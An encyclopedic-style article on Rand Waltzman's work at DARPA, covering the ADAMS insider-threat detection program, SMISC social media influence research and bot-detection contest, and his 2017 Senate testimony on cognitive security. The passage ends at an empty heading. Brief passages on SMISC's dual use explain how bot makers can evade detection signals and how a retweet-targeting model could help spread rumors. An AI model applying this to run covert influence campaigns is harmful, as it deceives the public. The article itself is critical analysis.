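# Rand Waltzman on AI, information warfare and cognitive security

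## Waltzman's career and the ADAMS insider-threat program

Rand Waltzman is an American computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence since 1983, much of that time for the US military or close to it. Writers on propaganda and online manipulation cite him mainly for his years at DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. There he created ADAMS, a program to detect trusted insiders who turn against their organization, and SMISC, a program on influence campaigns in social media. He later presented his concerns to the US Senate under the name "cognitive security".

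An information operation, or influence operation, is an organized effort to gain an advantage by shaping what a chosen audience believes or does. Disinformation, a narrower term, is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. For example, an army that drops accurate leaflets about surrender terms on enemy troops is running an information operation without disinformation.

A DARPA program manager's job is to "develop, execute, and transition" programs, according to *Dan Wallach*, DARPA's profile of a later manager in Waltzman's old office. The manager picks a problem, pays outside teams to work on it and tries to hand whatever works to a government user. Credit for the algorithms therefore belongs mostly to the teams. A manager like Waltzman is responsible for the choice of problem and for how the teams tested their solutions.

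### From Teknowledge to RAND

Waltzman's first AI job, in 1983, was at Teknowledge, which Potomac Institute's *Dr. Rand Waltzman* describes as the first commercial AI company in the world. According to The Org's *Rand Waltzman*, an online staff directory entry, he was a research assistant at the University of Maryland by late 1985 and also earned his doctorate there. The show notes to MAD Warfare Podcast's *May the Best Story Win w Rand Waltzman* (2025) trace his interest in manipulation to 1985, when he reportedly asked whether a machine could invent believable lies. The notes describe this as a thought experiment and mention no program he wrote to test it. Because they are promotional copy from forty years later, they are better evidence of how Waltzman sees his career than of any research result in 1985.

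Waltzman first worked at DARPA from 1989 to 1991, on AI and on getting computers to interpret images. He was then an associate professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, where his research ranged from digital entertainment to detecting cyber threats, and later a chief scientist at Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories. His second DARPA term lasted five years and had begun by October 2010. In June 2015 he joined the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where his last position was acting chief technology officer. In January 2017 he moved to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization in Santa Monica, California, where he became deputy chief technology officer.

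Waltzman left RAND in December 2020, according to The Org, but he kept a title there. The byline of Waltzman (2025), an essay in *Emerging Cognitive Threats*, lists him as "Adjunct Senior Information Scientist", and a note at the end describes him as "now retired - sort of". He co-founded the Information Professionals Association, a body for people who work on influence and information, and sits on the Board of Regents of the Potomac Institute, a defense and technology think tank.

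He has also had a commercial interest in the subject. In October 2021 Zignal Labs, a San Francisco firm that sells AI analysis of social media, named him to a nine-member advisory board, according to Intelligence Community News' *Zignal Labs announces public sector advisory board*. A Zignal vice president said the firm planned to work with the board to drive "further adoption" of its technology in government. The Org's undated entry still lists him as an advisor. Waltzman argues that governments need better tools against influence campaigns, and he has advised a company that sells them such tools. He held that view first, since SMISC and his Senate testimony both came years before the Zignal post.

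The same kind of tool can serve different purposes. In September 2025, it emerged that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a five-year, $5.7 million contract for licenses to Zignal's platform. Zignal advertises that it analyzes more than eight billion posts a day, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). In Roth's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon*, Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, called the purchase an "assault" on democracy and free speech. There is no sign that Waltzman was involved in the sale.

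### The problem: a trail that is obvious afterwards

ADAMS stands for Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales. DARPA invited proposals in October 2010, with Waltzman as the technical contact and a budget of about $35 million over two years. DARPA's *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS)* (2010) starts with the observation that after a soldier turns homicidal or a trusted employee turns malicious, investigators often find a trail in the records, sometimes an obvious one. The question is whether anyone could have noticed it in time to intervene.

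An insider threat is harm done by someone with legitimate access to an organization's systems. DARPA counted both careless and malevolent harm, but it wanted ADAMS to concentrate on people who had started out as "good guys" and to catch them before or shortly after they turned. Its intended users were counterintelligence staff.

DARPA used Fort Hood as its example, the Texas army base where Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed thirteen people in November 2009. About 65,000 people belonged to the base. DARPA estimated that a graph of one year of their emails and text messages, with each person as a point and each message as a line between two points, would have about 4.7 billion lines among 15 million points. It said that no established technique could find anomalies in that much data without an unacceptable number of false alarms.

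The estimate works out at 72,000 messages a year for each person on the base, or almost 200 a day, which seems high for what DARPA called a lower bound. That hardly matters, because even a tenth of the total would be nearly half a billion messages. A bigger problem is that a map of who messages whom would not contain what investigators were looking at in 2009, which was Hasan's writing, including a web post under his name that praised suicide bombers. DARPA acknowledged a similar limit when it warned that the structure of the graph alone would produce too many false positives. It asked bidders to add context from other sources, rank the results with reasons, and let the system learn from the analysts' corrections.

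### From activity log to analyst

One of the funded teams was PRODIGAL, which the contractor SAIC led with four universities. The team used data from about 5,500 employees of a large company that the researchers are not allowed to name. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, is the main account of PRODIGAL.

A commercial monitoring program on each employee's computer recorded logins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, print jobs, web pages and running software, around 1,000 actions per person per day. From this log the researchers computed more than 100 features for each "user-day", meaning one person's activity on one day. These included the number of files that went to a removable drive and their share of all file activity that day.

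Such numbers mean little without a baseline. Copying four hundred files to a USB stick may be normal for the person who does the backups. The team therefore compared each figure with the same employee's other days, with the employee's work group, or with the whole company. Comparing employees with their own other days worked best.

The next step is to score each user-day. One of the more successful algorithms, relational pseudo-anomaly detection, creates fake user-days by drawing each feature separately from the values in the real data. Each value in a fake day is plausible, but the combination often isn't. A fake day might have heavy printing but almost no file activity. A classifier learns to tell the fake days from the real ones, and real days that resemble the fakes get high scores. The computer then sorts the days by score, and a human analyst reviews them, starting with the highest.

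The score measures how unusual a person's activity is, which can reflect a new project or a looming deadline as well as a threat. The analyst has to work out the cause quickly. DARPA's planning example allowed five minutes for a first look and 60 looks per analyst per day. David Bader, one of PRODIGAL's leaders, said in Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* (2011) that analysts at the time faced thousands of anomalies daily.

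### The PRODIGAL tests

Real malicious insiders are too rare to test on, so the program inserted simulated ones into real data. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, wrote scenarios based on documented cases, picked real employees whose habits suited the scenarios, and added invented actions to their genuine logs. The researchers saw the answers only after they had submitted their rankings. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspire by email and instant message to steal technical files and found a rival company. The invented actions involved 13 employees and 98 user-days in September 2012, and six employees and 44 user-days in October. In October they made up only about half a percent of the conspirators' computer activity.

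The team used two main measures, the area under the curve (AUC) and lift. The curve plots the detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate. The AUC equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen planted case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lift is the share of planted cases among the top entries on the list, for example the first 50, divided by their share in the whole population. A lift of 1 is no better than random selection.

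The best results were strong on both AUC and lift. Senator and colleagues reported an AUC of up to 0.979 and a lift of 65 on the top 50 user-days, while Young, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*, reported lifts of 20 to 30 for several methods. But a detector can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, as three did in September.

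| Detector | AUC | Planted user-days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-anomaly detection, compared with own history | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Unusual file activity | 0.881 | 0 | 17 | 54 |
| "Ambitious leader" scenario | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The detector with the highest AUC gave an analyst with time for 500 cases only three hits, while the "ambitious leader" detector, with the lowest AUC of the three, gave 43. The team had built the latter from case studies of people who recruit colleagues to steal for them, which happened to be very close to what the red team planted. It skipped 33 of the 98 user-days because they didn't fit the pattern. Other detectors did worse than guessing. One based on web activity was useless because the planted thieves hardly used the web. The researchers rightly concluded that their metrics were "only as perceptive as the ground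 truth they employ".

Nobody can know in advance which detector will work best against the next insider threat. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, therefore combined many detectors into one ranking, without using labels that identified the threats, and tested it over eight months on thirteen kinds of scenario. The AUC of the combined ranking ranged from 0.72 in November 2012 to 0.90 in January 2013. The paper describes this as within 5% of the best single detector, which is true on average, but in September and October the combined ranking fell about 9% short. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017) extended the test to 16 months with a similar result.

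These are good tests by the standards of the field, because the background data is real and the researchers were blind to the planted scenarios. But they fall short of the question DARPA started with. The scenarios covered theft, sabotage and evasion on computers, and each ran for a month at most. A detector that finds a file thief may not help find someone planning a shooting. Young and colleagues also pointed out that an insider who changes slowly can establish a new "normal" and stay below the detection threshold. In 2013 the team called the system "not yet ready for deployment". By 2017 it was moving the prototype to operational users, and DARPA now lists ADAMS as complete.

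### False alarms and privacy

If, for illustration, one person in 1,000 is a real threat and a detector achieves a lift of 30, then 3% of the people it flags (30 times 0.1%) are real threats. In an organization of 100,000 that flags 1,000 people, analysts would find 30 of the 100 real threats, miss the other 70, and look into 970 innocent employees. At DARPA's rate of 60 first looks a day, one analyst would need about 17 working days to take a first look at all 1,000.

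The invented numbers are close to a real result. In October 2012, the detector with the highest AUC, 0.981, ranked the 5,500 employees by their activity over the whole month. Its top 100 included three of the six conspirators and 97 people with no planted activity.

The list is a large gain for an analyst who must start somewhere, since one in 33 people on it is a conspirator, compared with about one in 900 in a random search. It would be indefensible as grounds for suspending someone or pulling a security clearance. Whether the result counts as a failure therefore depends on what happens after someone is flagged, which AUC and lift do not measure.

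The privacy objection to ADAMS goes beyond its errors. Organizations already used the monitoring software on people they had some reason to suspect, but ADAMS needed everyone's records to establish what was normal. Bader described its targets as people on a "slippery slope", "before they've done any crime or anything illegal", so an employee could come under investigation for a change in habits.

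The researchers reported that the company supplying the data replaced names and other personal details with random codes, that the work took place in a closed facility, and that all use of the data was "with permission". Bader said that individuals as well as organizations must explicitly agree to such monitoring. These safeguards are reasonable for an experiment, but they would do much less to protect employees under a working system, because an analyst who wants to intervene has to turn the code back into a name, and because consent offers little protection when an employer makes it a condition of the job. The team next planned to analyze the topics and feelings in employees' emails and instant messages, looking for signs including resentment, detachment and personal distress.

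## The DARPA social media program and the dispute over its research

DARPA invited proposals for Waltzman's second program, Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC), in July 2011, nine months after the call for ADAMS, which was designed to detect insider threats. SMISC was designed to detect campaigns that use social media to change what people believe, and to find ways for the US military to respond to them.

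DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011) explains why the program was needed with a story about an online rumor of where a person was staying. Users began calling for a crowd to storm the place. Officials who happened to be watching put out messages that dispelled the rumor, and nobody attacked. DARPA said the officials had been lucky, and it wanted tools that would make such a response routine. It gave no name, place or date, so outsiders can't check the story.

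### What DARPA asked for

The call set four goals and listed technologies for each.

| Goal | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Detect and track the spread of ideas, deceptive messages and misinformation | Linguistic cues, information flow, topic trends, narrative structure, sentiment and opinion |
| Recognize persuasion campaigns and influence operations across sites and communities | Tracking ideas across communities, graph analysis, pattern detection, cultural narratives |
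| Identify participants and their intent, and measure a campaign's effects | Inferring identities, modeling new communities, trust analysis, network dynamics |
| Counter the messages of adversaries' influence operations | Automated content generation, bots, crowdsourcing |

If several hundred accounts started claiming that soldiers had poisoned a town's water, an analyst with the finished tools would notice the claim early and check whether the accounts were acting together. The analyst would find out who ran them and whether townspeople believed the story, then help write and spread a reply.

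DARPA listed automated content generation and bots eleven years before ChatGPT. It put them under countering adversaries, which suggests that it was thinking at least partly of bots that would carry American messages, though it did not say so. A later program summary, DARPA's *SMISC*, mentions only research to "characterize" automated content. In it, DARPA also promises to counter deception "with truthful information", a condition missing from the four goals of 2011.

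The day after DARPA issued the call, Rawnsley (2011) described SMISC in *Pentagon Wants a Social Media Propaganda Machine* as an attempt to get better at both detecting and conducting propaganda. That was a fair reading, since DARPA had asked for tools to "detect, classify, measure, track and influence events in social media".

DARPA planned to test the tools in a closed environment. It suggested a private social network of 2,000 to 5,000 people or an online role-playing game with tens of thousands of players, all of whom would have agreed to take part. A red team would run influence operations inside it, much as the ADAMS red team inserted simulated thieves into a company's logs. The researchers could then score each tool against known campaigns. However, people who know they are in an experiment may be more suspicious than usual.

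DARPA expected to spend $42 million over about three years. According to Waltzman's *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program*, the program cost about $50 million over four years and produced more than 200 papers, and none of the work was classified. The papers show that the teams were productive, but not that anyone in government used the results. In *The U.S. Is Losing the Social Media War*, Waltzman (2015) complained that the government was "not allowed to use" the technology to defend the country.

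### The contest to find 39 bots

*The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-week contest in February and March 2015 that produced one of the program's clearest results. Six teams searched a set of Twitter records for influence bots, which are automated accounts built to sway a discussion.

The records came from a separate competition in the fall of 2014, in which teams had run bots on Twitter to counter anti-vaccine activists. The company Pacific Social logged that competition and knew which accounts were bots. For DARPA's contest, it replayed partly redacted data in a simulated Twitter, with 7,038 accounts, about 4.1 million tweets and weekly snapshots of who followed whom. The targets were 39 bots that promoted vaccination, or about one account in 180, but the teams did not know how many there were. They also had to tell these bots apart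 from spam bots, bots on other topics, and bots that were neutral on vaccination or opposed to it.

A team earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found all the bots also earned a point for each day left in the contest.

| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Speed bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
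| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana University and University of Michigan | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

Sentimetrix, a company that Subrahmanian co-founded, won because of a bonus for speed. Without the bonus, the University of Southern California would have beaten it by a quarter of a point. The bonus made sense because finding a bot before an election is much more useful than finding it afterward.

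Sentimetrix began by profiling each account on 66 features at first and 175 by the end. Some features described the writing, such as odd grammar or sentences like those of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Others described behavior, such as posting all day without a break, or connections, such as following known bots. The features also included changes of opinion, because some bots had posted anti-vaccine tweets to get into the activists' conversations and later switched sides.

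The company's analysts found the first four bots by checking suspicious accounts by hand. A typical sign of a bot in the contest was mismatched details, such as a photo of a bearded older man on an account called MaryJones17 that mostly discussed college.

Sentimetrix then used those four to find 25 more. Bot makers usually write one program and vary its settings, so their bots resemble each other, and they often make the bots follow each other to look popular. The company grouped similar accounts with a clustering algorithm and examined the groups and networks around the known bots. With 29 bots, it had enough examples to train a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two classes from labeled cases, and the company used it to find the last ten.

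Five of the six teams found every bot, and none of those five made more than nine wrong guesses. These are excellent results, but the contest was easier than real detection in several ways. The teams knew that bots were present and which side they were on. A server also reported immediately whether each guess was right, so every guess gave the teams a new labeled example. An analyst who flags a suspicious account on a real platform may never find out who runs it. Only two teams had designed the 39 bots, which helped any method that looks for similarities among bots.

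The results also provide little evidence about accounts run by today's language models, which don't write like ELIZA and can keep a profile consistent. Shared timing and suspicious connections may still expose a group of such accounts, but an operator who knows about these signs can vary them too.

### What the Guardian reported

SMISC was the subject of a public dispute before the bot contest. On July 8, 2014, the Guardian reported that DARPA had paid for studies of users on Twitter, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Kickstarter. According to Scripps News' *DARPA Funds Wide-Ranging Social Media Analysis, Says Report*, $8.9 million had gone through IBM and $9.6 million to universities, including Georgia Tech and Indiana University. The studies covered Occupy activists, how fans respond to celebrities such as Justin Bieber, and how memes spread.

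DARPA had publicly announced the program three years earlier. The Next Web's *The US military runs studies on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit* (2014) relayed the more troubling news that some researchers had sent messages to "unwitting participants" to see how they would respond. The public had just learned of Facebook's emotion experiment, in which the company changed what users saw in their feeds to study the effect on their mood. Silicon Republic's *US military conducted social media studies on manipulating users* (2014) explicitly compared DARPA's research with this experiment and pointed out that Facebook had not asked for consent.

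The comparison does not fit the research on Occupy Wall Street, the American protest movement against economic inequality. For *The Digital Evolution of Occupy Wall Street* (Conover, Ferrara and colleagues, 2013), researchers at Indiana University, which received SMISC money, collected 1.82 million public tweets with Occupy hashtags, then followed 25,000 randomly chosen users over fifteen months. They did not contact any users or change what users saw. More than 40% of the active users in the sample posted about Occupy in the third week after the first protests, but fewer than 5% did in the last three months of the study. The researchers concluded that the movement had mostly attracted people who already cared about politics and already talked to each other.

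An IBM study with SMISC funding is much closer to the Facebook case. In *Who Will Retweet This?* (2014), Lee, Mahmud and colleagues wanted to predict which strangers would pass on a message if asked. In June 2012 they set up 17 Twitter accounts and sent automated requests to 3,761 people. Nine accounts called "Public Safety News" sent local crime stories to users in the San Francisco Bay Area. The other eight sent news about bird flu to people who had tweeted about it.

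The researchers gave each account 19 followers that they had also created. They spread the requests over many accounts to keep up "a reasonable pretense of human behavior" and to avoid suspension for spam. About 3% of the Bay Area group and 8% of the bird flu group retweeted the message. The 155 people who shared the bird flu news together had more than 184,000 followers.

Other experiments used volunteers on closed networks, including an invented social network called "FaceFriend". These were closer to what DARPA had proposed in 2011.

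DARPA told the Guardian that it supported academic research based on "analyses of publicly available discussions". That describes the Occupy study well but leaves out the retweet study, in which the researchers started the exchange themselves. In his later account of the program, Waltzman stresses that everything was "completely public and out in the open". This is a good answer to a charge of secret research, but not to the complaint about consent, because publishing a paper does not help someone who received a message two years earlier without knowing it was part of an experiment.

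### Consent

Researchers commonly study public posts without asking each user, and it is hard to see how the Occupy study could have harmed someone whose tweets it counted. The retweet study needed a better justification because it involved deception. Recipients of the messages did not know that they were in an experiment or that the sender's followers were fake.

The harm was probably small. Each person in the main study got one request, with a link to a real news story, and could ignore it. Facebook's users did not have that choice because they could not see that the company had changed their feeds. Still, some people might have refused to help if they had known the request came from a military-funded project, and those who agreed were lending their credibility to a stranger.

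DARPA's call required an ethics board and then a military office to approve any research on human subjects before the researchers could spend DARPA money on it. Lee and colleagues mention neither consent nor an ethics review. This does not prove they broke the rules, because a board can waive consent for low-risk research. But they could easily have told people about the research afterwards, since they contacted 50 of the retweeters to ask why they had agreed to retweet, and 33 replied.

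The data for DARPA's bot contest has a similar history. It came from a separate competition in which anti-vaccine activists interacted with bots, some of which pretended to share their views. SMISC had not ordered this deception but reused its results.

### Privacy

DARPA required researchers to certify that they had not collected personally identifiable information about Americans "in contravention to" privacy laws and Pentagon policies. They could therefore use personal data where those laws and policies allowed it. News reports made the rule sound stricter. The Next Web, for example, wrote that researchers were not allowed to use personally identifiable information.

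For the retweet study, Lee and colleagues collected each person's profile, connections and up to 200 recent posts. From the posts they calculated 103 measures of personality and word use, including agreeableness, modesty and signs of anxiety. All of the posts were public, but the users had not chosen to publish assessments of their personalities.

The risk from the Occupy data depends more on who holds it. Conover and colleagues reported only totals and averages, but to get them they had to store the posts of 25,000 people who had tweeted about a protest movement, including posts on unrelated subjects. Police could use the same collection as a list of possible protesters to watch. In January 2026, an article listed on Security Boulevard's *Social Media Monitoring* page reported that ICE was using a social media and phone surveillance system to track protesters.

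### "Everybody except the United States government"

Waltzman believes the US government has too little access to social media data. In a 2018 interview with the journalist Tamlin Magee, he complained that the Chinese, the Russians, Hezbollah and the Mafia could freely use Americans' public posts, and so could "everybody except the United States government".

His main example was the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office set up in 2016 to counter terrorist messaging and later foreign disinformation. He said its staff could not download data directly and saw only a cleaned-up version without usernames. He asked how they should "craft a message" if they didn't know whom they were talking to. He traced some of the caution to Total Information Awareness, a DARPA project from 2002 that aimed to find terrorists by combining data from many agencies. Congress was so alarmed that, in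 his words, "DARPA was almost shut down", and he said the episode still affected his work ten years later.

The complaint is false if taken literally. In *Pentagon Exposed 1.8 Billion Social Media Posts From Facebook and Twitter*, Roberts (2017) reported that a security firm had found a Pentagon collection of posts on unprotected Amazon servers. *Social Media Monitoring* (2018), by the privacy group EPIC, describes nearly 300 pages of documents showing that the Department of Homeland Security monitored social media more widely than it had told the public. ICE has since bought access to Zignal's platform.

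Waltzman had made a more careful version of the argument in 2015, when he wrote that government lawyers applied old laws so cautiously and inconsistently that the result was "massive confusion and paralysis". This is compatible with the evidence that the Pentagon can hold more than a billion posts while an office whose job is to answer propaganda can't see who is posting it.

But he treated two kinds of restriction as one. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records that agencies keep about people, and State Department lawyers cited it when they stopped analysts from profiling dangerous groups. The other law he criticized bars intelligence agencies from action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Waltzman objected that nobody can guarantee that Americans won't see a message meant for foreigners, so officials use the law to block almost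 any online operation. This is a real difficulty, but Congress could let analysts see the usernames in a foreign campaign without making it any easier for intelligence agencies to influence American voters.

It is also unclear whether more data would help much. At a 2017 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Cyber-Enabled Information Operations* (2019), Waltzman said that "spectacular restrictions and lawyers" made talented young recruits wonder why they had joined the government. Clint Watts, a researcher on Russian influence who testified beside him, agreed that the government wasted its talent, but he had little faith in its existing monitoring tools. He said they had failed to detect the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's interference in the 2016 election, while he and his colleagues had tracked the Russian campaign with home computers and a credit card. If Watts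 is right, the government has a greater shortage of skilled analysts who understand the adversary than of data.

### Dual use

SMISC's tools were useful for attack as well as defense, as the retweet study shows most plainly. Lee and colleagues trained a model on people's personality scores, activity and past retweets, and used it to choose whom to ask for a retweet. In a live test in July 2013, 19% of the people it picked shared the message, compared with 4% of people picked at random and 9% of those with the most followers. The researchers had emergency alerts and blood donation appeals in mind, but someone could also use the model to find people likely to spread a false rumor. It might work less well for this, since some retweeters said they trusted the news outlet behind the link.

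Bot detection is more clearly defensive, but a bot maker can use a published list of warning signs to evade it. The maker can give each account a new photo, stop it from posting at night and keep it from following the maker's other bots. Bots that post less and don't promote each other also reach fewer people, however.

In 2015 Waltzman complained that adversaries had "unrestricted use of our own technology against us". This was partly because DARPA had planned from the start to let the teams publish freely, an openness he was proud of. Secrecy would have kept some methods from adversaries, at least for a while, but it would also have hidden the program's conduct. IBM's researchers described in their paper how they treated 3,761 strangers, so anyone can check it.

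## The 2017 Senate testimony and the case for cognitive security

After Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, Congress wanted to know how to prevent a repeat. On April 27, 2017, Waltzman, then at RAND, was one of four witnesses before the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity. His written testimony, "The Weaponization of Information", argues that the United States was defending its computers while doing little to defend the people who use them.

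Waltzman's argument starts from three changes that he attributed to the internet and social media. He said influence had become "democratized", because anyone can now reach a large audience at very little cost, and "quantifiable", because they can measure how people respond and adjust the message. It had also become "concealable", because people often don't know who wrote what they are reading or notice how a website's design steers them.

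None of this requires breaking into a computer, so network defense does not stop it. Waltzman illustrated this with the denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a server so many empty messages that it stops working. In what he called a cognitive denial-of-service attack, the server runs normally, but its users get so much junk that they can't find the messages they need. He called the missing defense cognitive security, which means protecting the perception and judgment of individuals and groups from manipulation.

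### How it differs from computer security

Computer security experts already studied how attackers deceive people, which they called "social engineering". A typical social engineer phones an employee, pretends to be from the IT department and asks for a password. In his testimony, Waltzman repeated three contrasts he had drawn between this work and cognitive security in *A Center for Cognitive Security*, a 2015 draft proposal.

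Social engineers usually target a few individuals, while cognitive security concerns biases that someone can exploit in large groups. Social engineers deceive people to get into a computer, while the people behind an influence campaign want the change in belief or behavior for its own sake. Waltzman also wanted cognitive security to rely on formal models and measurement, whereas discussions of social engineering had been mostly descriptive.

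The last contrast was more a hope than a fact in 2017. Only one of the four main examples Waltzman gave the Senate includes a measurement of the message's own effect.

### Where the terms came from

Waltzman used "cognitive hacking" to mean an attack that works by changing what people believe, whether or not anyone breaks into a computer. George Cybenko's team at Dartmouth College had already been using the term since 2002. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) defined it as an attack that relies on changing users' "perceptions and corresponding behaviors".

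Their main example was a false press release from August 2000, which claimed that the technology company Emulex was under investigation and that its chief executive had resigned. News services passed it on without checking. The share price fell from $113 to $43 before trading stopped, and more than three million shares changed hands at the artificially low prices. *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) traces the idea back further, to Martin Libicki's 1994 distinction between attacks on hardware, software and meaning.

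The origin of the term "cognitive security" is less clear. The podcast page *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security*, from the Information Professionals Association, which Waltzman co-founded, credits him with coining it. But in March 2014 AAAI, the main American association for AI research, held a symposium called "Social Hacking and Cognitive Security on the Internet and New Media". Its announcement described influence as "democratized" and "significantly more quantifiable", in sentences almost identical to ones Waltzman used a year later.

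He may have helped write the announcement or borrowed from it. Another possible author is Tim Hwang, who co-wrote Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2014), *Reports of the 2014 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*. The description of Hwang's 2012 talk, *I'm Not a Real Friend, But I Play One on the Internet*, had already proposed treating human networks "as if they were computer networks", for attack and defense. It is safer to say, as Thompson and Guillory do, that Waltzman's testimony popularized the term among national security specialists.

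### Operation Valhalla, 2006

Waltzman opened with a story from Iraq. In March 2006 a US special forces battalion fought a death squad of the Jaish al-Mahdi, a Shiite militia, destroyed its weapons and freed a badly beaten hostage. Within an hour, before the soldiers were back at their base, other militiamen had laid the dead on prayer mats and photographed them. They put the pictures online and said in Arabic and English press releases that the Americans had murdered unarmed men at prayer.

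The soldiers had filmed the whole operation, but the Army took three days to respond. It then investigated for 30 days, during which the battalion could not fight. Waltzman told the senators that the soldiers had killed 16 men and captured 16, while his written testimony gives 16 or 17 killed and 17 captured, a difference that does not affect his point.

His account is close to the US military's. He cites an article by Cori Dauber in *Military Review*, an Army journal, for details. At the time, Shiite politicians in Iraq accused the troops of killing worshippers in a mosque, and American commanders denied that anyone had entered one. Waltzman also leaves out the Iraqi special forces who took part in the raid.

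The story is good evidence that a slow reply can turn a victory in battle into a defeat. It is weaker evidence about social media, since Twitter did not open to the public until that July. Waltzman also called it an early demonstration that adversaries could watch American reactions in real time, but his account does not describe the militia doing so. Replying faster may not require new technology. Clint Watts, his fellow witness, said that rapid response teams in Iraq had countered terrorist propaganda by publishing live footage from the scene.

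### The Moscow hashtag, 2011

Waltzman's example of cognitive denial of service came from the protests after Russia's parliamentary election in December 2011. Organizers planned a demonstration on Moscow's Triumfalnaya Square and tweeted instructions with the hashtag #Triumfalnaya. According to *Opening Statement of Rand Waltzman*, pro-government forces then flooded the hashtag with ten junk tweets a second, "bringing the whole process to its knees".

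The computer scientists Kurt Thomas, Chris Grier and Vern Paxson later documented the flood, tracing about 440,000 tweets on the election to 25,860 fraudulent accounts, though they described the attacker as unknown. But Waltzman exaggerated its effect. Hundreds of people still came to the square, where the police arrested many of them, and a few days later tens of thousands protested elsewhere in Moscow. The case shows that someone can make a public channel useless without damaging the server, but not that this can stop a protest whose organizers have other ways to reach people.

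### The Associated Press tweet, 2013

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US stocks lost roughly $136 billion in value and regained it within about five minutes. Most investors therefore lost nothing, but anyone who sold at the bottom lost money.

This is Waltzman's best-measured example, and he rightly said that it combined a technical attack with an understanding of how traders would react. It is also the one that ordinary computer security could most easily have prevented, with a stronger login. Twitter introduced two-step login the following month. The Emulex hoax had done much the same thing to one company thirteen years earlier, so only the speed and scale were new.

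### The mislabeled video, 2013

The last and deadliest case happened in northern India, where a Hindu girl complained that a Muslim boy had verbally abused her, and her brother and cousin reportedly killed him. As tension rose, someone posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption that identified the victims as Hindus and the mob as Muslim. The footage was not from India. It took 13,000 troops to put down the violence that followed.

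Waltzman wrote that rumors spread "like wildfire" that a mob had murdered the brother and cousin. A mob did kill them, and in 2019 an Indian court convicted seven men of the murders. The video was false, but it seemed to show a real event, which helps explain why people believed it. Politicians and community leaders also gave inflammatory speeches at mass meetings, so nobody can say how many of the roughly 60 deaths the video caused.

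Waltzman argued that cognitive hacks succeed when the audience is "already predisposed" to accept them because they appeal to existing fears. That fits the events in India well, but it complicates the case for cognitive security because it means that removing the video might not have prevented the riots.

### What Waltzman proposed

The senators were mainly interested in Russia. Waltzman told them that Russia conducts information operations all the time, while Western governments do so only during hostilities. He considered Russian techniques fairly crude, perhaps because they had met little resistance, and said that existing technology could already identify many bots and paid trolls. He expected the Russians to improve once someone began countering them, which would start an arms race.

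His main proposal was a nonprofit Center for Cognitive Security outside the government, with six functions:

1. Bring together experts, from psychologists to political campaigners, to develop policies and strategies.
2. Set technology goals, and find products and research that could meet them.
3. Work out with users how to apply the technology.
4. Set a research agenda.
5. Develop training materials and hold workshops and conferences.
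6. Maintain a response team that identifies influence campaigns and sends out warnings.

Waltzman told the senators that the center "would not be operational", which is hard to reconcile with a response team. The difference matters because a center that publicly accuses people of running influence campaigns needs much more public trust than one that only does research.

Waltzman wanted the US government to pay all the center's costs for the first five years. He conceded that this could make the center look like a government instrument and damage its credibility, and suggested private foundations and international bodies such as the United Nations as alternative funders. Foundation money would help, but two of the twelve items on the research agenda in his 2015 draft involve "semi-automated narrative creation" to counter adversaries. A center that writes persuasive stories would find it hard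 to present itself as a neutral source of warnings, whoever paid for it.

Waltzman also asked for a study by an organization like the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. The study would identify the laws and policies that obstruct information operations, propose updates to them, and recommend an organization to manage cognitive security. The request followed from his complaint that lawyers kept officials from using social media data.

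He recommended that each country facing Russian campaigns have its own "whole-of-nation" defense, because their histories and institutions differ. Government, the military, intelligence agencies, industry, the media, universities and citizens' groups would coordinate, with "discreet" support from US special operations forces. He didn't explain in the testimony how journalists could coordinate with the military and intelligence agencies and still be credible to people who already distrust the government.

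The shared tool would be an "information map", a constantly updated database of who passes information to whom. It would show Russian sources, such as the television station RT, foundations, friendly political parties and trolls, and the institutions they target. If false stories usually moved from a Russian website through a local party to a national newspaper, the defenders could warn the newspaper before the next one arrived. Waltzman said such maps already existed in forms that others could adapt, but he named none.

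The senators did not ask about any of this, and Waltzman answered only two questions. On protecting private networks, he said the government should encourage companies to tell each other about attacks, which they tend to hide from shareholders. On recruitment, he complained about the restrictions that frustrate young staff. Senator Bill Nelson's question about how to "inoculate the public" against false news was the closest to Waltzman's subject, but the other three witnesses answered it.

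### Is the problem human or technical?

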